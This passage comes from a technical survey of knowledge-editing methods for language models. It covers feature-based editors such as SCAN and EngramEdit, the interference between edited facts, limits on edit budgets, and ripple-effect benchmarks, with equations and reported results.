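
Chen and colleagues' editor, FeatureErase, uses features to make a model forget private information. They tested it on PrivacyParaRel, a set of private facts they built for the test. They report that, compared with neuron-based editors, FeatureErase erased facts more often, generalised better to reworded questions, and did less damage to the model's general abilities.

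This suggests that features are a better guide than neurons to where to edit. But neurons are a low standard for generalisation, since the knowledge-neurons method hardly improved on the unedited model's paraphrase score in the 2022 comparison. Erasing a fact is also easier than making the Space Needle edit, because any wrong answer counts as success.

### SCAN: one prompt and a circuit

*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct attempt to edit from one sample. It runs the model once on the edit prompt and uses ready-made transcoders at every layer to record which features are active. It then estimates how these features produce the old answer.

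The estimate takes the form of a graph. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the parts of each MLP output that the transcoder failed to reproduce, and the old answer. The weight of the link from feature $u$ to a later node $v$ is

$$A_{vu} = \frac{\partial M_v}{\partial z_u}\, z_u$$

where $z_u$ is the strength of $u$ and $M_v$ is the activation at $v$. This is a first-order estimate of how much $v$ would lose if $u$ were zero. Influence can also pass through intermediate features, so SCAN adds up paths of every length:

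$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The sum has finitely many non-zero terms because influence runs only forwards through the layers. SCAN keeps the strongest links to form a circuit, then selects the features in it that are active at the subject's last token. Gradient descent then changes these features' outputs until the model gives the new answer on the edit prompt.

The model's own weights stay the same. SCAN stores the altered features with the fact, and for each new prompt it builds another graph and compares the two sets of selected features, $F_1$ and $F_2$, by their Jaccard similarity:

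$$J = \frac{|F_1 \cap F_2|}{|F_1 \cup F_2|}$$

SCAN adds the stored change to the model's activations if the number of features shared by two sets, divided by the number of distinct features across both, exceeds 0.25. Two sets of 300 features reach this threshold when they share 120.

Success depends on which features the editor uses. The prompts "The mother tongue of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes is" and "Arend Lijphart is a native speaker of" both activate two features that stand for languages in general. Neither feature is active in a reworded prompt about Stieltjes that begins with where he was born. An editor that relied on these features would affect the prompt about Lijphart and miss the rewording. Over 1,000 CounterFact facts on Qwen3-8B, the average overlap between all the features selected for the edit prompt and those selected for its paraphrases was 0.26, compared with 0.30 for its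 neighbours. With only the features at the subject's last token, the overlap was 0.59 for paraphrases and 0.16 for neighbours.

After 1,000 successive edits, SCAN's scores nearly matched the percentage of prompts that this threshold classified correctly. All figures are percentages for CounterFact, and success is again judged by the model's top prediction.

| Model | Paraphrases above the threshold | Paraphrase score | Neighbours not above it | Neighbourhood score |
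|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 93.8 | 89.3 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.2 | 98.3 | 93.1 | 93.0 |

So once SCAN recognises the fact, the stored change nearly always produces the new answer, and almost all the difficulty is in recognition. This is some evidence that one prompt and a dictionary can be enough. But CounterFact makes recognition easy, because a program that searched the prompt for the subject's name would also separate paraphrases from neighbours. A harder test would use other names for the subject, or other facts about it.

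Liu and colleagues also report that SCAN scored 86.7% on paraphrases with Llama-3.1-8B, while the weight editors AlphaEdit and MEMIT scored 39.6% and zero. The weight editors' scores are suspiciously low, since in the *SUIT* experiments AlphaEdit scored 88.7% and MEMIT 74.0% on a closely related model, after the same number of edits in batches of the same size. Liu and colleagues estimated the covariance from 3,000 samples, which should be plenty if these are whole articles, because they would then supply over a million keys. A more likely cause of the low scores is the limit on how much an editor can change the value, which they set more than five times higher for MEMIT than for AlphaEdit.

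The model kept its general abilities through 3,000 SCAN edits, as expected, since SCAN changes the model only when it detects a fact. But SCAN needs transcoders at every layer of the model and a new graph for each prompt.

### Models with built-in units

Some architectures have separate, reusable units built in, so an editor doesn't need to train a dictionary afterwards. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses one such architecture to study learning from a single example. The editor gets one plain statement, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis". The edited model is then tested on more natural text, such as a paragraph about the country that leads up to the name of its capital. For capitals, the edit succeeds if the model gives the right name a probability of at least 20%. The edit can raise the model's loss on general text by at most 0.001%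 to 0.1%, depending on the test.

Hewitt and colleagues' main model was a Backpack, which stores several sense vectors for each word, about 800,000 in total. It predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words so far. Context changes the weights but not the vectors, so a change to one vector can take effect in any text that uses the word. For each example, they selected about ten sense vectors and fine-tuned only those. In one comparison, this improved the success rate by 4.8%, compared with 0.3% for the next best method.

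All the methods learned from the same single example, so this is stronger evidence than most for choosing the right units. The improvement is small in absolute terms, though, perhaps partly because of the strict limit on damage. Hewitt and colleagues also added the change in the Backpack's predictions to the predictions of GPT-J, a model 35 times larger. Under the strictest limit, this improved GPT-J's success rate by 4.1%, compared with 1.0% for editing GPT-J directly.

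In one study of Pythia models, ordinary transformers with up to 6.9 billion parameters, LoRA did better than both full fine-tuning and MEMIT. LoRA uses gradient descent to learn a low-rank addition to the weights. Unlike MEMIT, it does not compute an explicit key, so its better result shows that a carefully computed key is not always an advantage when the edit is made from one sentence and tested on a long, natural paragraph.

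EngramEdit works on a newer kind of model that looks up stored vectors for short sequences of tokens (n-grams). At "Alex" in "the employer of Alex", the model might look up one vector for "of Alex" and another for "employer of Alex". The vector for "of Alex" is the same in every text that contains those words, so the editor can identify exactly which vectors two wordings share without reading any activations.

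EngramEdit first asks the model to generate other wordings of the edit prompt, with an emphasis on varying the words just before the subject. It searches for one change that produces the new answer across all of them. It then divides this change among the n-gram vectors by solving a least-squares problem:

$$U = (A^\top A + \Lambda)^{-1}A^\top B$$

Each row of $A$ marks the n-grams in one wording, and the matching row of $B$ is the change needed for that wording. The rows of $U$ are the changes to the stored vectors. The diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds a penalty for each n-gram, which is larger for short or common n-grams because more unrelated texts contain them.

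A simple case shows why the number of wordings still matters. Suppose $P$ wordings all contain "of Alex" but each has a different word before it. Let the penalty be $\lambda_2$ for the shared two-word sequence and $\lambda_3$ for each three-word sequence. The solution puts the following share of the intended change into the vector for "of Alex":

$$\frac{P}{P + \rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\lambda_2(1+\lambda_3)}{\lambda_3}$$

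A new wording with only "of Alex" in common receives exactly this share. With $\lambda_2 = 0.2$ and $\lambda_3 = 0.1$, the share is 0.31 for one wording and 0.82 for ten. The expression for the share has the same form as the estimate for an averaged key, with $\rho$ in place of the ratio of noise to mean. Even an editor that knows the units perfectly needs several samples to identify which ones the rewordings have in common.

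After 2,000 successive CounterFact edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite, EngramEdit scored 97.0% on the 4,000 held-out paraphrases and 85.2% on neighbours, down from 86.8% before editing. MoEEdit, which changes MLP weights in models of this type, scored 67.1% on paraphrases and 63.5% on neighbours. These scores use the lenient comparison of the new and old objects. On zsRE, *EngramEdit* reports that a version without the reuse penalties scored 94.0% on paraphrases, and that also removing the generated wordings lowered this to 85.4%.

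Extra wordings improved results on paraphrases mostly by helping the researchers choose which n-grams to change (the address). Also using them in the search for the change itself (the value) added some further improvement. About 2% of the paraphrases contained no n-gram that the editor had changed for that fact, and these accounted for half of all failures. In Guo and colleagues' results on diffusion models, additional views mainly improved the value. The results probably differ because n-gram lookup depends so strictly on the exact words.

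That strictness is also a limitation, because another name for the subject usually has different n-grams and would miss the changed vectors unless the generated wordings had included that name. A sparse autoencoder could in principle give both names the same features.

### Comparisons with equal samples

Few of these experiments separate the benefit of features from the benefit of more data. *EngramEdit* does so in one test by giving four editors the same generated wordings for each fact. EngramEdit still did better on paraphrases than an editor that fine-tunes the same kind of n-gram vectors directly, while the two performed similarly on edit prompts and neighbours. Its advantage over that editor therefore comes partly from how it uses the samples.

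*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) compares an edit that uses a trained dictionary with one that uses a single sample, both in an image classifier. Flovik trained a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's activations and used it to make the classifier stop recognising one class, such as churches. The method finds the feature that is strongest on average for that class, then shrinks each final-layer weight in proportion to how much the feature contributes to that weight's input. The single-sample edit is a ROME-style rank-one edit to the same layer, with the key taken from one picture and no covariance matrix.

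Both edits reduced accuracy on the chosen class to near zero and hardly affected the other nine. So the dictionary, despite all the activations used to build it, did not visibly improve on one sample. However, a classifier's last layer is an easy case, because training has already grouped pictures of the same class together. Facts in a language model have no class labels, and the prompts that should trigger them vary more.

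For language models, a more informative experiment would vary the number of prefixes with and without knowledge of the features. SUIT would work well for this, since an editor can remove the common part from a single reading as easily as from an average. If common directions hold most of the context noise, one reading with that part removed should work almost as well as twenty. But SUIT's main experiments always start from the averaged key, so they can't show whether the 10,000 keys used to find its directions would reduce the number of samples needed for later edits.

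### What a dictionary can miss

An editor can use only the features in its dictionary. The transcoders that SCAN used have between 16,384 and 163,840 features per layer, far fewer than the number of people, places and products a model may know about. A minor mathematician such as Stieltjes is unlikely to have a feature of his own. The model more likely represents him as a combination of general features, many of which it also uses for other people. SCAN's settings of 200 to 450 features per fact, rather than a few that identify one subject, are consistent with this.

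Flovik trained the dictionary from ten different starting points and got somewhat different features, although edits that used them had similar effects. With 100 classes instead of ten, more features were shared by several classes, and the edits had more side effects.

Reconstruction error may be a more serious problem for editing facts than its overall size suggests. Training penalises squared error, so a dictionary first learns the directions along which activations are large in ordinary text. ROME relies mainly on directions along which they are small, because these best distinguish one subject from another. A dictionary could therefore reproduce most of an activation and still lose the part that identifies the Space Needle.

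The two-input layer from before gives an extreme example. Its inputs have mean squares of 4 and 1, and the edited key is $(1, 1)$. A dictionary that reproduces only the first input accounts for 80% of the total mean square, but only 20% of the key's whitened similarity to itself. An editor restricted to this dictionary can raise the output at the key by 5 only with the weight change $(5, 0)$, which disturbs ordinary text five times as much as ROME's.

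## Can an edit reach every rewording and leave other facts alone?

An edit at the Space Needle's key changes the layer's output on every other text by the edit gain times the intended change, $\delta$. This applies both to reworded questions and to texts about other subjects. For a second fact with key $k_2$, the unwanted change (interference) is therefore $g(k_2)\,\delta$.

In the two-input layer from before, the edit at $(1, 1)$ adds 5 at that key and 3 at $(1, 0.5)$. The 3 is generalisation if $(1, 0.5)$ is the key of a reworded question about the Space Needle, but damage if the key belongs to Seattle's library. The edit adds nothing at a key such as $(1, -0.25)$, which is at right angles to the edited key after whitening.

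With many edits, the interference adds up. After $n$ edits, the output for an unedited fact with key $k$ has moved by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i(k)\,\delta_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gain of the $i$-th edit and $\delta_i$ is its intended change, given the weights just before that edit. A fact that was itself edited suffers only from later edits, because its own edit set the output exactly. The oldest edits therefore suffer most.

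### How much different facts overlap

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, measured the gain of one fact's edit on another fact's key. They compared the keys of every pair of 128 CounterFact subjects, at every layer of eleven models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-13B. Every layer had some overlap between keys. Most gains were close to zero, but a few were very large.

In the first layer of GPT-J, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had a gain of 1.00, as did Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. An edit there that changes Mayakovsky's native language to French therefore does the same to Bukovsky's. Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs are closely related in meaning. A simpler explanation is that the names end alike, since ROME reads the key at the last token, and the first layer has added little information from earlier tokens to it. ROME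 normally edits later layers, where Hu and colleagues found other overlapping pairs.

They attribute the overlap to superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. But 128 keys could easily all be at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. Their overlap may come from everything else the layer stores, or just from similar names.

Larger models in the same family generally had a distribution of overlaps with a sharper peak at zero relative to the tails, which Hu and colleagues read as weaker superposition. Their measure, kurtosis, describes the distribution's shape and would stay the same if every overlap doubled. They also found that whitened keys in the last layer of two Llama models were mostly nearly perpendicular to each other, while the raw keys were not. Whitening probably produces much of this by itself, because unrelated keys in so many dimensions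 are nearly perpendicular once no direction dominates.

Hu and colleagues conclude that interference grows linearly with the number of edits until the model fails. Their measurements suggest slower growth for a typical fact, because the overlaps average zero and many should cancel. If a typical gain is 0.02 and the signs are random, the combined interference is as large as one full edit after about 2,500 edits, compared with 50 if every gain had the same sign. The number for real edits is probably in between, since batches often contain similar facts with similar new answers.

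### A theorem about perfect edits

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, argues that no edit can be both perfectly general and perfectly specific once a model has more features than dimensions. Let $n$ features have directions $w_j$ in $d$ dimensions, with $\alpha = n/d > 1$. If an edit changes one feature's value from $v$ to $v'$ exactly, the theorem gives a lower limit for the average change at the others:

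$$\text{average of } \|\Delta w_j\| \;\ge\; \frac{c}{\sqrt d}\,\|v'-v\|\left(1-\frac1\alpha\right)$$

Here $c$ describes the size of the overlaps between features. If each edit has size $\eta$ and the model tolerates a total disturbance of $\tau$, the number of edits it can take is

$$K^* = \frac{\tau\sqrt d}{c\,\eta\,(1-1/\alpha)}$$

For Llama-2-7B, Guo uses $d = 4{,}096$, $\alpha = 2.1$, $c = 1.10$, $\eta = 0.87$ and $\tau = 0.1$, which gives a budget of about 13 edits.

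The basic idea is sound. If the other keys span the whole space, the edited key is a weighted sum of them, so an update that changes nothing at those keys also changes nothing at the edited key. The proof of the numerical limit is weaker. It treats the overlaps as random draws, which would make $c$ about 0.8. The budget instead uses 1.10, which the thesis introduces as an upper limit on overlap. The proof also assumes that cancelling interference at some features leaves the rest unchanged.

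A short calculation avoids both problems and doesn't require random keys. Put all $n$ keys, including the edited one, into a matrix $K$, and let $\ell_i = k_i^\top(KK^\top)^{-1}k_i$. ROME's formula, with $KK^\top$ as the covariance, gives the exact edit with the smallest total squared change, which is $\|\delta\|^2/\ell_i$. The edited fact accounts for $\|\delta\|^2$ of this, so the other facts share at least

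$$\|\delta\|^2\left(\frac{1}{\ell_i}-1\right)$$

The $\ell_i$ add up to $d$, so their average is $d/n$, and the average of $1/\ell_i$ is at least $n/d$. The total squared interference, averaged over the choice of fact to edit, is therefore at least $(n/d-1)\|\delta\|^2$. This bound applies to every update that hits its target exactly, not only the minimum-norm update.

The theorem rules out zero interference, but it still allows a single edit to work without changing any other answers. With Guo's values for $d$ and $\alpha$, the other facts must move by a root-mean-square average of at least 1.1% of the intended change. A shift that small would not change an answer that has a comfortable lead over the alternatives. The edit also doesn't have to be perfect, since a gain of 0.4 was enough to turn "Seattle" into "Paris" in the earlier example.

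The theorem also defines "perfect generalisation" narrowly, as producing the exact new value at one key, which most researchers would call efficacy. This definition doesn't cover rewordings. Requiring the new value at several keys for the same fact could raise the minimum disturbance, as in the earlier example with two keys, but could not lower it.

The budget of 13 is less secure than the theorem. Guo treats successive edits as independent, but the combined interference of independent edits should grow with the square root of their number. With the same inputs, this gives a budget of about 85, which grows in proportion to $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$. The budget also depends on which dimension is used. The figure 4,096 is the width of Llama-2-7B's residual stream, while ROME's keys have 11,008 entries. An $\alpha$ of 2.1 implies about 8,600 features, which would fit into the larger space without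 having to interfere. The true number of features may be far higher, but nobody knows it well enough to calculate a precise budget.

Guo's experiments agree with the $\sqrt d$ rule. The observed budget rose from about 5 edits in GPT-2 Small to 13 in Llama-2-7B, a factor of 2.6, while $\sqrt d$ rose by a factor of 2.3. On Llama-2-7B, the share of 5,000 trivia facts that survived ROME edits fell from 99.1% after one edit to 90.8% after 10 and 58.1% after 50. However, Guo calibrated $\tau$ on the same kind of trivia test, and values between 0.05 and 0.15 would predict budgets from 6 to 19 edits. For MEMIT, the theory predicted 38 edits, but retention had fallen below 90% by 25. Edits can still work beyond the budget. GPT-J has the same residual width as Llama-2-7B, yet after Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 successive edits to it, most of the new facts still passed the lenient paraphrase test,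 though specificity fell.

### When keys come in clusters

Similar subjects have similar keys, so real keys are not spread evenly. In *TANSAR*, Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) study how this affects a simple associative memory that works alongside an unchanged language model. The memory stores each fact as the product of a key and a value and sums the products, without ROME's covariance matrix. They note that correlation between keys lets a paraphrase retrieve the right fact but also causes interference between facts.

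They simulated keys with 1,024 entries, grouped around 64 topics. The mean squared interference was 4.2 to 4.5 times as large as with evenly spread keys. If the acceptable mean squared error is a quarter of a value's squared length, the memory can hold 257 facts with evenly spread keys but only 58 with clustered ones. Subtracting the average key from every key, a much cruder correction than whitening, raised the clustered capacity to 101. No arrangement of the keys could store more than 1,280 facts at that error level.

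The memory still gave correct answers far beyond these limits. With 4,096 clustered facts, the squared interference averaged 17 times the squared length of a value, but the stored value closest to the output was still correct for 99.5% of the facts. The interference pointed in many directions and rarely favoured any one wrong value. A language model also chooses its answer by ranking alternatives, so it may tolerate interference similarly, though its alternatives are less random.

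Abdulla and colleagues also deleted facts one at a time. In this memory, deleting a fact moves a neighbour's output by exactly the overlap between the two keys, the same amount as adding it. A typical neighbour's output moved by 1.8% and the nearest one's by 16.1%, but no answer changed. Averaging over random facts would hide the larger effect on the nearest neighbour.

### Facts about the same subject

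Questions about two facts can contain exactly the same key if the facts share a subject. *ALOE* gives the example of a birthplace edit that should leave the person's employer unchanged. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) tested such cases in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*. They trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch on three-token facts (subject, relation, object) built from 200 invented entities and 50 invented relations. In one collection of facts, every pair of entities was equally likely to be linked, while in the other a few entities had many links, as in real data.

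The tests after each ROME edit covered the new fact with another name for the relation, other facts about the same subject, and facts with the same relation but a different subject. The table shows the percentage of top predictions that were correct.

| Links and model size | New fact, reworded | Other facts, same subject | Other subjects, same relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 6 layers | 95.1 | 57.2 | 100.0 |
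| Even, 12 layers | 45.2 | 39.6 | 99.8 |
| Even, 24 layers | 17.3 | 35.9 | 99.1 |
| Uneven, 6 layers | 76.6 | 47.6 | 99.9 |
| Uneven, 12 layers | 72.3 | 24.8 | 99.9 |
| Uneven, 24 layers | 75.9 | 16.5 | 99.8 |

The subject comes first in these prompts, so renaming the relation cannot change the subject's key. All the failures in the first column must therefore come from the value or the later layers, and a better estimate of the key would not have prevented any of them.

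Other facts about the same subject mostly didn't change to the new object. In the 12-layer model with even links, the old answer remained more probable than the new object for 89.8% of these facts, but the model still output the old answer for only 39.6%. It output some third answer for about half of them. The new value had lost information about the subject's other facts, much like the essence drift that Meng and colleagues described.

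The size of the interference doesn't fully explain which facts changed. In the two 24-layer models, facts that shared only the relation received 77% and 80% as much of the update as facts that shared the subject, yet almost all were unharmed. Among facts about the same subject, those with relations similar to the edited one were more likely to change. Takahashi and colleagues also found that, in the data with uneven links, editing well-connected entities did more damage, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.94. This is partly because an entity with more facts has more facts that can be damaged.

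A second edit to the same subject can also erase the first. ROME sets the output at the shared key to exactly the second value, so the first fact survives only if that value also contains it. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested six editors on three models using S2RKE, a test set they built with an average of 4.9 facts per subject, compared with 1.1 in CounterFact. ROME, MEMIT and PMET (a variant of MEMIT) all did much worse when the edits shared a subject. Fine-tuning and the other methods were less sensitive to this, but also less successful in general. The first edit in a sequence did much worse when the last edit had the same subject than when it had a different one.

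In Duan and colleagues' pilot test, concentrating the same total number of edits on fewer subjects lowered success on edit prompts and paraphrases but left the neighbourhood score and perplexity unchanged. Neither of those standard measures of side effects would reveal the problem.

### Facts that depend on one another

Some facts are linked, so that changing one means others must change too. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a two-layer model on 2,048 entities arranged in three different rings. The facts it learned were each entity's neighbours up to four places away in either direction, so moving one entity ought to change several other facts. Before editing, the model recalled between 94% and 99% of the facts in each ring, and its internal vectors formed matching rings.

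A single ROME edit could lower accuracy on facts it should have left alone. When the edit replaced the correct entity with the one next to it, accuracy on a ring of entities that the edit should not have touched fell by 1.9 points. Accuracy fell by 66.7 points when the new entity was two places away, and by 75.5 when it was three places away. Even edits that corrected the model's own mistakes lowered accuracy by about 22 points. Larger drops in accuracy accompanied larger changes in the distances between the entities' internal vectors, a distortion that Nishi and colleagues call representation shattering.

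A more distant entity requires a larger change in output, so the interference formula predicts more damage. But the rise from 1.9 to 66.7 points is too steep to be proportional to that change. The damage probably becomes severe once the edit pushes the vectors past the points where answers change, and a two-layer model has little opportunity to correct it.

The effect was milder in a large model. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to make 36 edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct, each giving a false answer about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another. As the false answers moved from one to three months away from the truth, the ring formed by the months became more distorted, and the model's score on a general reasoning test gradually fell.

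Some edits should therefore change other facts too. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) separates the facts that should change from those that should not. If an edit replaces the US president, the First Lady should change too, but the country's capital, currency, language and continent should stay the same. These are all facts about the United States, so the key cannot separate the two groups.

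### What protection costs

An editor that knows the key of a vulnerable neighbour can require the update to be zero there. In the two-input layer, suppose the neighbour's key is $(1, 0)$. The only update that adds 5 at $(1, 1)$ and nothing at $(1, 0)$ is $(0, 5)$. It raises the disturbance to ordinary text from 20 to 25, and it adds only 2.5 at the rewording $(1, 0.5)$, where ROME's update adds 3. In general, if the two keys have a whitened cosine of $\rho$, protecting the neighbour multiplies the disturbance by

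$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

That is 10% more disturbance at $\rho = 0.3$, but more than five times as much at $\rho = 0.9$. At $\rho = 1$, as with two facts about the same subject, it is impossible.

Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, protect neighbours through the value instead. When they change the iPad's maker from Apple to Honda, they search for a change that makes the model answer "Honda" for the iPad but still answer "Apple" when they add the same change to a prompt about the iPhone 11. They use one such neighbour per edit and repeat the whole edit until the model's output is close to the target. The table shows how often (in percent) the correct object was the top prediction on CounterFact, without and with the neighbour.

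| Model and editor | Paraphrases: without | with | Neighbours: without | with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 38 | 36 | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-2 XL, PMET | 31 | 29 | 67 | 85 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 79 | 75 | 63 | 81 |
| GPT-J, PMET | 72 | 69 | 65 | 80 |
| Llama-2-7B, PMET | 72 | 47 | 70 | 26 |

On the two GPT models, paraphrase scores fell by 2 to 4 points while neighbourhood scores rose by 15 to 34 points. The repeated edits broke Llama-2-7B, raising its perplexity to 1,414. Without the neighbour term, the trade-off reversed. Repeating MEMIT's edits four times on GPT-2 XL raised the paraphrase score from 22% to 35.7% and lowered the neighbourhood score from 75% to 68.7%.

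*KLOD* (2026) reports a similar trade-off when the editor increases a penalty for changing the model's other predictions. Across 3,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the larger penalty raised specificity from 35.3% to 47.4% but lowered generalisation from 48.2% to 45.1%.

A method from November did not force this choice. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, add a penalty on the sum of the absolute entries of the intended change $\delta$. This pushes unimportant entries towards zero, so that two edits are less likely to use the same ones. They call the method STO, for Sparse Target Optimization, and justify it with the inner product of two updates:

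$$\langle\Delta_a,\Delta_b\rangle = (\delta_a^\top\delta_b)\,(u_a^\top u_b)$$

Here $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the rows that determine which keys receive each edit. If $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$ are at right angles, the product is zero whatever the keys are.

The edits can still affect each other. At the first fact's key $k_a$, the second edit adds $\delta_b\,(u_b^\top k_a)$, which can be large. But this term doesn't directly cancel the first edit's intended change, and that may be what matters most for choosing between answers.

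With STO, the average size of $\delta_a^\top\delta_b$ fell from 541 to 251, while the model's loss on the new facts rose only from 0.0152 to 0.0161. After 2,000 CounterFact edits in one batch to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy on paraphrases was 71.7%, compared with 70.4% for MEMIT. The model's top prediction stayed the same on 70.0% of the specificity prompts, compared with 41.9% for MEMIT. On zsRE, accuracy on paraphrases rose from 73.5% to 82.6%. MEMIT was evidently causing more interference than these edits required, so a better value could improve both paraphrase accuracy and specificity before any theoretical limit applied.

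### What more samples can change

The earlier estimate for averaged keys separates the avoidable part of the trade-off from the rest. It gave an expected gain on rewordings of $s/(s+t/N)$, where $s$ is the size of the subject's whitened mean $m$, $t$ is that of the context noise and $N$ is the number of contexts. By the same reasoning, the gain on a neighbour with the mean $m'$ is about

$$\frac{m^\top m'}{s+t/N}$$

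Using more contexts raises the gains on rewordings and on the neighbouring fact in the same proportion. With $t = s$ and an overlap $m^\top m'/s$ of 0.3, going from one context to twenty nearly doubles both gains, and the neighbour's rises from 0.15 to 0.29. The editor could then use a shorter value and keep the original effect on rewordings. This would nearly halve the squared disturbance to ordinary text, but interference with the neighbour would be exactly the same as with one context.

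Sampling the key in more contexts removes the damage caused by a noisy estimate but doesn't change the overlap between subjects. Samples of the neighbours are more useful for reducing damage from overlap, because they identify the directions the edit should avoid. Avoiding those directions removes little of what identifies the subject when a neighbour is moderately similar, but would remove most of it when the neighbour's key is nearly identical.

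For facts about the same subject, no number of key samples can help at that layer, because both facts need an output from the same key. Only prompts about the subject's other facts, used in the search for the value, could help. Dong and colleagues' joint search for one value recovered only some of the John Smith facts, which suggests that such prompts can remove only part of the problem.

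## Do methods that learn from many sentences reach more than an edit at one key?

Averaging a key over prefixes prepares an edit for prompts that name the subject and concern the edited relation, but not for questions whose answers follow from the edit. If the question is which country the Space Needle is in, the later layers still have to derive France from the new value. A question about the tower that Seattle built for the 1962 World's Fair doesn't contain the subject's name. A method that learns from whole sentences can train on some that state these consequences.

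*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* introduced a test set for such consequences, RippleEdits. One of its edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The test set asks six kinds of question about an edit like this:

- Logical generalisation: who is Carminowe's sibling? This reverses the edited statement.
- Compositionality I: what is the profession of Prince's sibling?
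- Compositionality II: who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records?
- Subject aliasing: who is the sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson?
- Preservation: does the model still name Tyka Nelson as a sibling?
- Relation specificity: does the model still know who Prince's mother is?

The set has 2,000 edits about recent facts, 1,000 about random facts and 1,000 about popular subjects. Scores cover only edits that worked on their own prompt, and only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. An edit with no side effects would therefore score 100% on relation specificity. The table gives accuracy in percent for GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three subsets.

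| Editor | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Logical generalisation | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.9 | 37.7 | 26.5 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 35.3 | 39.1 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| MEND | 17.0 | 13.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

ROME and MEMIT got fewer than 40% right on each of the four kinds of question, and destroyed more than 60% of what the model had known about the edited subjects. They did about as well on the second kind of chain, which never names the subject, as on the first. The model may sometimes build a similar key from a description. Logical generalisation was much harder for popular subjects. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% with random facts and 5.5% with popular ones.

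In a sample of 200 ROME failures on LLaMA, the model gave its original answer in 20.5% of cases, avoided answering in 45%, and produced something wrong or irrelevant in the rest. So the edit affected the model's answers to most of these questions, which suggests that the problem is often in the value or the later layers rather than a missing key.

Accuracy on other names for the subject was always at least 86.8%, compared with the 61% that Yan and colleagues measured for ROME on Llama-2-7B. The filter probably explains much of the difference, since it keeps only names the model already connected with the fact.

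The best results came from writing the new fact into the prompt after the words "Imagine that", which takes one sentence and changes no weights. On average, this beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA. A model can evidently derive many consequences from a single statement in its prompt, so a shortage of examples can't be the only reason weight edits fail to produce them. When Singh ran RippleEdits on Qwen2.5-7B in 2026, retrieving the fact and adding it to the prompt was still ahead, scoring 43.8% against 16.8% for AlphaEdit and 14.5% for ROME.

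### A fact as a distribution of prompts

Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, blame the use of a single edit prompt. Their method starts from a set of prompts that the edit should affect. GPT-4 or a similar model writes 100 paraphrases of the edit prompt. For the tests on implied facts, it also writes implications, such as "The son of the US president is" for an edit that changes the president. *SAKE* uses ten implications per fact for GPT-2 XL and about 50 for Llama-2-7B.

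SAKE leaves the weights alone and changes the activation at the prompt's last token in the final layer, just before the model converts it into word probabilities. It needs two sets of activations. The source set comes from running the prompts on the unedited model. For the target set, an instruction before each prompt makes the same model give the new answer. SAKE then looks for the map that turns the first distribution into the second while moving the activations as little as possible, a problem known as optimal transport. If both distributions are Gaussian, with means $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ and covariances $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_t$, the solution is $m(h) = Ah + b$ with

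$$A = \Sigma_s^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\,\Sigma_t\,\Sigma_s^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_s^{-1/2}, \qquad b = \mu_t - A\mu_s$$

In one dimension, $A$ is the target standard deviation divided by the source standard deviation. Suppose the source activations have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the target activations have mean 10 and standard deviation 3. An activation of 3 is one standard deviation above the source mean, so it moves to 13, which is one standard deviation above the target mean. Adding the difference between the means would move it to 11.

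SAKE applies its map only when a new prompt lies within a set distance of the centre of the fact's own prompts so, like SCAN, it must first detect that the prompt concerns the fact.

Scialanga and colleagues also gave MEMIT the extra prompts by entering ten implications as edits alongside the main one. The table shows accuracy in percent on the popular subset of RippleEdits.

| Model and method | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Other names | Relation specificity |
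|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 38.6 | 16.7 | 52.0 | 39.4 |
| MEMIT with ten implications | 20.7 | 0.0 | 10.1 | 14.7 |
| SAKE | 50.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 | 58.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, ROME | 27.5 | 8.3 | 47.7 | 29.9 |
| MEMIT with ten implications | 17.2 | 7.9 | 8.5 | 48.8 |
| SAKE | 44.3 | 27.6 | 53.3 | 56.9 |

SAKE did better than ROME throughout, but in most columns it still missed about half of the questions or more. MEMIT with the implications did worse than ROME on everything except specificity in Llama. Scialanga and colleagues conclude that optimising several implications about one subject harms the edit. Much the same happened with the facts about John Smith, where MEMIT had to write different values at identical keys. Extra sentences help an editor little if it can set only one output for all of them.

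On 2,000 CounterFact edits, SAKE scored 84.9% on paraphrases with GPT-2 XL and 82.0% with Llama-2-7B, compared with 73.7% and 68.2% for ROME. SAKE's specificity was slightly higher than ROME's on GPT-2 XL but lower on Llama, at 85.6% against 93.5%. In a run on 150 edits, 50 paraphrases instead of the full 100 were enough for SAKE to reach 84%.

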